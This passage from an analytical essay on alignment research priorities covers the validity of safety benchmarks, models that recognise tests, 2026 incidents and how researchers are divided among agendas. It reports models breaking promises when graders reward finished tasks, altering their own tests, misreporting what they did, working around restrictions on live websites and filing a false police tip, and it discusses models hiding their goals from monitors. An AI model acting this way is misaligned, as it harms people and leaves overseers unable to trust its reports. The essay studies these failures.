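Only the first term measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time gets 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks much better even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

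A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods is more truthful. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers leave problems like truthfulness to general progress and work on those that persist or get worse. Scores assigned by coin toss would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation alone doesn't prove that a test is good.

The paper recommended that developers of new safety tests report the tests' correlation with capability, and that companies stop presenting closely correlated tests as evidence of safety. It criticised Google DeepMind, for example, for using part of a bias test called BBQ in this way. Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported for new models. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy was more closely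 related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may get this wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same safety label often ranked models differently. For tests of bias and of refusing harmful requests, many correlations were near zero or negative. An improvement on one test is therefore weak evidence of an improvement on another. The tests may still be well made, since words such as "bias" cover several things.

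The newer tests for agents, AI systems that use tools for multi-step tasks, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct and r is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has p = 0.527 and r = 1, which gives a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

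Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Incompetence may have helped its AgentHarm result, because an agent that can't finish a harmful task scores the same as one that refuses.

The August study avoided some of these problems. It compared each small model with itself before and after training, so a better score could not come from switching to a bigger model. It also used several tests for each problem and ran audits of up to five turns, whereas *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed used only single-turn interactions. But nobody has checked the study's scores against how the retrained models behave in long-term use.

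### Models that react to the test

Højmark and colleagues applied their measurement to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they had taught it the reverse. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

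The late copy's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The results for coding style were similar. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Two models that had learned to alter the tests that graded their code also followed the grader's preferred style more than the original models did.

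All the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Released models also receive safety training, which may reduce the problem but could instead teach a model what graders look for. The model would then score well in tests and might still misbehave when it detected no signs of monitoring.

Models can also recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in most of Anthropic's made-up scenarios. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preference through documents rather than a prompt, partly because a model that read about it in a prompt might suspect a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 did suspect a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

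In alignment, Goodhart's law applies to the researchers, who may optimise the wrong measure, and also to the model, which may detect what they are measuring and behave better because of it. Virologists don't face the second problem, because a virus can evolve resistance to a drug but can't detect that it is being tested. Psychologists study people who may guess an experiment's purpose, but they don't usually train those people on thousands of similar experiments first.

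Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, sound models pass a test 95% of the time, and flawed ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose flawed models recognise the test 80% of the time and always behave well when they do. They then pass 84% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 9%. Running more tests of the same kind would help little if the model recognises them all.

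### Releases and incidents in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the cancellation, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

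In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the tip and the police's complaint that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

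One reading is that the tests work. OpenAI found a serious problem before the public did and gave up a valuable release because of it. A company with no reliable way to measure deception would probably have released the model.

Alternatively, methods for fixing misbehaviour may lag behind the models. OpenAI could measure the problem but did not fix it in time for the planned release. Some of Anthropic's incidents happened during the evaluations. Feedback on the false tip took two months, while Claude's experiments on small models took half an hour.

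Both readings are partly right. Companies can evidently detect some misbehaviour that they can't yet reliably prevent. These cases are less informative about misbehaviour that the tests miss, because neither company's reports would include a model that passed by hiding a flaw.

### Whether the hardest failures lie ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, thinks current models are mostly well aligned but worries about future ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the main problems. They can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose this source of feedback once models do things too complicated for people to follow.

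Researchers have already seen models pretend to share their developers' goals. But those models were easy to catch, because they wrote down their reasoning and misbehaved in made-up scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such behaviour better.

Hubinger is most worried about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. Such tasks reward a model for gaining money and influence, and enough training on them may produce an agent with lasting goals. It would have a reason to behave well during training, so that developers don't change those goals. Training would then have no misbehaviour to correct, and the goals could be almost anything. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that companies had done little training of this kind but were moving towards it.

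One commenter replied that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses, and AI has improved smoothly enough to allow this. Another objected that even smooth growth can produce larger and larger jumps between models. A third answered that this depends on the measure, and that the jumps don't seem to be growing when measured by how often people prefer a new model's answers to the old one's.

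The automated researchers give this reply some support, because alignment methods can improve as the models that develop them improve. Claude Sonnet 5 made progress on a model slightly more capable than itself. But everyone can see when a bridge has collapsed, while developers can learn from a model's failure only if they notice it, and Hubinger worries about failures that a model would hide.

Hubinger also wants AI systems to do much of the research, but thinks people must work on the hard problems too, or they won't know what to ask the AI systems for or how to judge the results. One proposal is to build model organisms of the long-task problem before it appears in ordinary models. Hubinger expects these model organisms to provide evidence that the hard problems are real. A commenter pointed out that a good experiment should also be able to show that the problems aren't real.

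### Marks on the checklist

Empirical alignment needs separate assessments of how well it reduces misbehaviour that researchers can already observe and how well it prevents misbehaviour that a more capable model might hide, because these are very different goals.

| Item | Known misbehaviour, December 2026 | Hidden misbehaviour in future models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2 | 1 |
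| Validity of the proxy | 1 | 0 |
| Tractability | 2 | 1 |
| Shared tests | 1 | 0 |
| Funding | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest mark | 1 | 0 |

For known misbehaviour, a 2 for tractability is slightly generous, because researchers often don't know why a model misbehaves. But fairly simple changes to training reduced all ten problems in the August study, and the copies of Claude built on one another's results. Validity gets a 1 because improvements often carry over to new tests, but nobody has shown how well they carry over to real use. Shared tests are plentiful, but many give conflicting results and few use fresh data.

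Researchers studying hidden misbehaviour can get quick feedback from model organisms, but they may not learn until much later whether real models fail in the same way. This research therefore scores 1 for feedback and 0 for validity. Researchers could raise the validity score by using model organisms to predict how a particular kind of long-task training would change a model, then comparing the prediction with a real training run.

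## From prospects to priorities among the agendas

The marks in the last three sections rate how well placed each line of work is to advance. A funder needs to know where one more researcher would do the most good. This is a slightly different question, because a line of work can have excellent prospects and already employ all the people it can use.

| Line of work, December 2026 | Feedback | Validity | Tractability | Shared tests | Funding | Total |
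|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment: known misbehaviour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Interpretability: auditing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Interpretability: full reverse-engineering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Theory: ARC's estimation work | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Empirical alignment: hidden misbehaviour in future models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Theory: agent foundations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

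A difference of one point means little, since another scorer could easily reverse it. But the bottom two rows differ only in funding. Experimenters have a large advantage over theorists when they study misbehaviour they can already observe, but they lose most of that advantage when they study models that don't exist yet.

### The case for following the feedback

A common argument for favouring the experimental agendas goes roughly like this:

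1. Better feedback brings faster progress.
2. Interpretability and empirical alignment have better feedback than agent foundations.
3. Progress in those two agendas reduces the risk that matters.
4. Therefore, added effort should go to them.

Few people in alignment dispute that feedback speeds up research. Altair accepts this but argues that the feedback doesn't have to come from experiments, and mathematics is a good precedent for that. Feedback isn't enough on its own, though. Teams in the protein-folding contest got excellent feedback for a decade but barely improved.

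Resolution disputes the claim that experimenters have better feedback, arguing that a proof checker is stricter than a benchmark. This argument is fair for ARC's estimation work, where researchers can compare every method with sampling, but much weaker for agent foundations, where the difficulty is usually in the definitions.

Most of the disagreement is about whether progress on current models reduces the risk from future ones. According to Arb Research, people who improve models by repeated adjustment tend to assume, among other things, that language models might develop into artificial general intelligence, that progress will be fairly smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that it will be hard for a model to deceive its developers at the first attempt. Someone who accepts all this can expect today's methods to keep working with modest changes. Hubinger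 accepts much of it for today's models but doubts that it will hold once companies train models on long tasks in the real world.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion about what an extra person would add doesn't follow, because the premises only concern how fast an agenda moves as a whole. If hundreds of people already work on the fast agenda and ten on the slow one, an extra person might still achieve more in the slow one.

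### Wentworth's streetlight objection

John Wentworth rejects the claim that current progress reduces the risk that matters. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers worked on problems where they could make visible progress, and that these were rarely the problems that would decide whether people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI.

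According to Wentworth, this happens without anyone intending it. A newcomer tries one of the hard problems, makes no progress and moves to something more manageable. Those who switch publish more, so they attract funding and students, and the students learn to regard the manageable problems as the field's real work. Eventually only a small minority still works on the hard problems.

Sparse autoencoders fit this description quite well. Arb Research's review lists 44 outputs on them and related methods for the year to November 2025, more than for any other kind of interpretability work, although Google DeepMind had made autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Participants in Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly when they settled for a ruby and left most of the diamonds undiscovered. Neither case shows that the hard problems Wentworth has in mind are the right ones,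 or that putting more people on them would solve them.

Researchers who work on current models have three replies. First, they can make important problems testable now, by choosing proxy tasks as Google DeepMind does or by building the model organisms that Hubinger proposes. Second, they expect the next models to resemble the present ones, so a method that works now has a reasonable chance of working on them. Third, people who work on problems they can't yet test may not know when they have found something, or may trust a mistake for decades, as physicists did with von Neumann's theorem.

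The reply about resemblance is the most important, and researchers can partly test it by checking whether fixes developed on one generation of models keep working on the next. Regular success would weaken Wentworth's objection, while regular failure in ways nobody predicted would strengthen it. But even a long record of success would be weak evidence about the first model able to hide its goals from its developers, which is the case Wentworth worries about.

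Some theory can also be tested on existing networks. The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that most current explanations of how language models fail in unfamiliar situations are devised after the failure, and that developers need a quantitative theory that could have predicted it. One problem it lists is whether a few large-scale measurements could forecast when a model in training is likely to start scheming. Without such a theory, it argues, developers are "building AGI through trial-and-error". Such work would meet part of Wentworth's objection and still give researchers something to measure.

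### Who works on what, and who pays

In its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated the number of full-time researchers on most lines of work. It also guessed how hard a version of the alignment problem each line of work is meant to handle. In the worst-case version, models commonly seek power and can deceive their developers from the start.

| Line of work | Full-time researchers | Version of the problem |
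|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models' outputs) | more than 500 | average |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | worst |
| Sparse coding (including sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 | average |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | not given |
| Natural abstractions (including Wentworth's work) | 1–10 | worst |
| Heuristic explanations (including ARC's work) | 1–10 | worst |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | worst |
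| Agent foundations | not given | worst |

The theoretical entries that have estimates, including a few not shown here, total 14 to 73 people, far fewer than the 500 or more who work on iterative alignment.

These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects. The same person can appear under several entries. The figure for iterative alignment covers the teams at most large AI companies that turn a trained network into a product, and much of their work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Arb Research also says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so its count probably misses some early theoretical work and may have a streetlight effect of its own.

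The review covers the year to November 2025 and estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, the field would double in a little under four years. If every line of work grew equally fast, each would keep its current share of the field.

The review lists funders for most entries but not the amounts they gave. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also paid for the review, appears under many entries. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, according to Manifund. AI companies pay for most of the work on their own models, and outsiders don't know exactly how much they spend on alignment.

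Theory has become much better funded since the review. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. The grant equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to the whole area in 2025, though Resolution works on several kinds of theory and only some of the money supports agent foundations. Part of Resolution began as Timaeus, a group that received its initial funding of $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023. Manifund uses this example in an appeal for donations, so it naturally chose a success, but the example shows how little money a new theoretical group may need.

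The UK's Alignment Project is spread more widely. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The Alignment Project gives up to £1 million per project, and its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. For the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded, so at least some researchers outside the AI companies want to do this work but can't get the money.

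Interpretability has other sources of funding. Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deception in language models, according to *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders. A separate programme offered up to $5 million for research on understanding and controlling the risks of advanced AI.

### Kitcher's division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why a community of scientists can do better by keeping some people on the approach that is less likely to work. For example, chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule can study it with X-rays or build models and see which ones fit. Each method becomes more likely to succeed as more chemists use it, but each additional chemist helps less than the one before. If all the chemists choose the more promising method,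 the last few will add almost nothing.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two approaches. With n researchers, the favourite succeeds with probability

0.5(1 − e^(−n/50)),

and with m researchers, the long shot succeeds with probability

0.2(1 − e^(−m/10)).

However many people join, the favourite's chance of success can't exceed 50% and the long shot's can't exceed 20%. If all 100 researchers work on the favourite, its chance is 43%. The hundredth researcher adds only 0.14 percentage points to that, while the first person to work on the long shot would give it a 1.9% chance.

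To maximise the sum of the two probabilities, the community should move people to the long shot until one more person would add equally much in either place. This happens when

0.01e^(−n/50) = 0.02e^(−m/10).

Since n + m = 100, the solution is m = (2 + ln 2)/0.12, or about 22. The favourite then has a 39% chance and the long shot 18%, for a total of 57%. Even if all 100 researchers agree that the favourite is better, the community gains by having 22 of them work on the long shot.

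Kitcher also noticed that ambition can help. Suppose the people on a successful approach share the credit equally, and each researcher goes wherever their expected share is largest. They will keep moving to the long shot until it has about 35 people. This is more than the ideal 22, but the total is still 56%, so researchers who only want credit do much better than if they all joined the favourite. This may not work as well in alignment, because companies and reviewers can recognise a better benchmark score immediately, while a theorist may wait many years for credit.

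### When the agendas depend on each other or time is short

Adding the two probabilities gives the chance that at least one approach succeeds only if they never succeed in the same circumstances. Other assumptions change the best split:

| Assumption | Researchers on the long shot |
|---|---|
| The approaches succeed in different circumstances | 22 |
| They succeed independently, and one success is enough | 20 |
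| The long shot works only where the favourite also works | 0 |
| They succeed independently, and both have to succeed | 28 |
| Everyone has half as much working time | 28 |
| The long shot's best possible chance falls from 20% to 5% | 11 |

(The last two rows maximise the sum, as in the original example.)

Arb Research's guesses suggest that iterative alignment and agent foundations are meant for different circumstances. Methods that reduce visible misbehaviour may be enough if alignment is fairly easy, and agent foundations is meant for the case where those methods fall short. Each may also depend on the other, since a definition of a corrigible agent would be of little use without a way to train a model to fit it, and a training method needs a well-defined goal. Both possibilities favour keeping a sizeable minority of researchers on theory.

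Short timelines have two opposite effects. If everyone has half the time, both the favourite and the long shot are further from the point where extra people stop helping, and in this example the long shot gains more from the people it gets. But theoretical work often has to happen in order, so ten people can't always finish in one year what one person would finish in ten. A deadline may therefore reduce the long shot's best possible chance, which is what MIRI came to believe about agent foundations. In this example, the best split keeps somebody on the long shot unless its best possible chance is below about 1.4%.

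The curves are invented, so the example can't show how many people should work on agent foundations. It also assumes that the first person achieves the most, whereas a lone theorist may achieve little without colleagues. But even if the long shot were hopeless with fewer than 40 people, putting 40 people on it would give the community a total of 55%, compared with 43% if it put none.

The more serious problem is that nobody knows how likely any alignment agenda is to succeed, even at best. The checklist can't settle a disagreement between someone who gives agent foundations a 20% chance and someone who gives it 1%. But so few people work on theory that someone would have to be very pessimistic about it, or think it useful only where other methods already work, to conclude that the next researcher should work on something else.

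### How AI researchers would change the ranking

AI systems already do some alignment research, and they are much better at some parts of it than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, separates three kinds of work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a goal somebody has already specified. Conceptual research means working out what the goal should be, how to reach it and how to measure progress. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it while it learns. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

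This division cuts across the three agendas. Agent foundations is almost entirely conceptual, but the experimenters also do some conceptual work, because Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual. Designing the measure is often the hardest part of an empirical project. Once it exists, an AI system can try to improve the score, as Claude did in Anthropic's study of automated researchers.

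Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated early, because it needs nearly the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, which companies are automating anyway. Funders therefore don't need to speed up this automation. They should pay more attention to the work that AI-run experiments will depend on, especially choosing the metrics those experiments should try to improve.

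In the example with 100 researchers, suppose AI assistance makes each person on the favourite ten times as productive and doesn't help anyone on the long shot. The best split then puts 61 people on the long shot instead of 22. Moving those 39 people gains only about two percentage points, because both approaches are by then close to their limits. Raising the limits would then be more valuable. More experiments can't do this if they measure the wrong thing, but a more valid measure might.

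Heavy automation could even make matters worse. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers may be better at reasoning about how to train an aligned system than at measuring whether they have succeeded. If so, thousands of automated researchers optimising for the best available measure of alignment could produce a less aligned model than a small team that followed its own judgement about training.

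Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no dependable signal of progress. Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, while some other kinds may be unusually difficult to evaluate. A reader of the essay added that companies can judge research on AI abilities by revenue and try again when it fails. People have to judge alignment research themselves, and they may be wrong and may not get another attempt.

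*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise because they lack clear criteria for success. Even an honest AI doing this research could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, and a company might release a misaligned model because of it.

The researcher David Demitri Africa argues that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out other people's plans and invest in researchers with good judgement. AI can suggest ways to turn an informal worry into mathematics, but people still have to judge whether the mathematics captures the worry, and Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. His advice seems right in direction but probably goes too far. Many researchers develop their judgement by carrying out experiments, and a field that stopped hiring beginners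 might run out of experienced people.

On this view, an additional person would be most useful doing conceptual work in any of the three agendas. For example, an experimenter could check whether a safety score predicts how models behave in use, and an interpretability researcher could look for a stricter test of whether an explanation is true. Agent foundations would benefit too, but it would have to compete with these projects, which usually have better feedback.

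The ranking would change again if AI systems became good at conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt thinks that would nearly solve the alignment problem, because such systems could prepare the automation of everything else. Until then, empirical and direct work mainly have to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Direct work might eventually go further by having an AI system that already cares somewhat about being aligned help decide how training should change it. The system would then apply its full abilities to the task. But developers would first need to be confident that its values were good enough, and they would have to judge this with the same imperfect measures.
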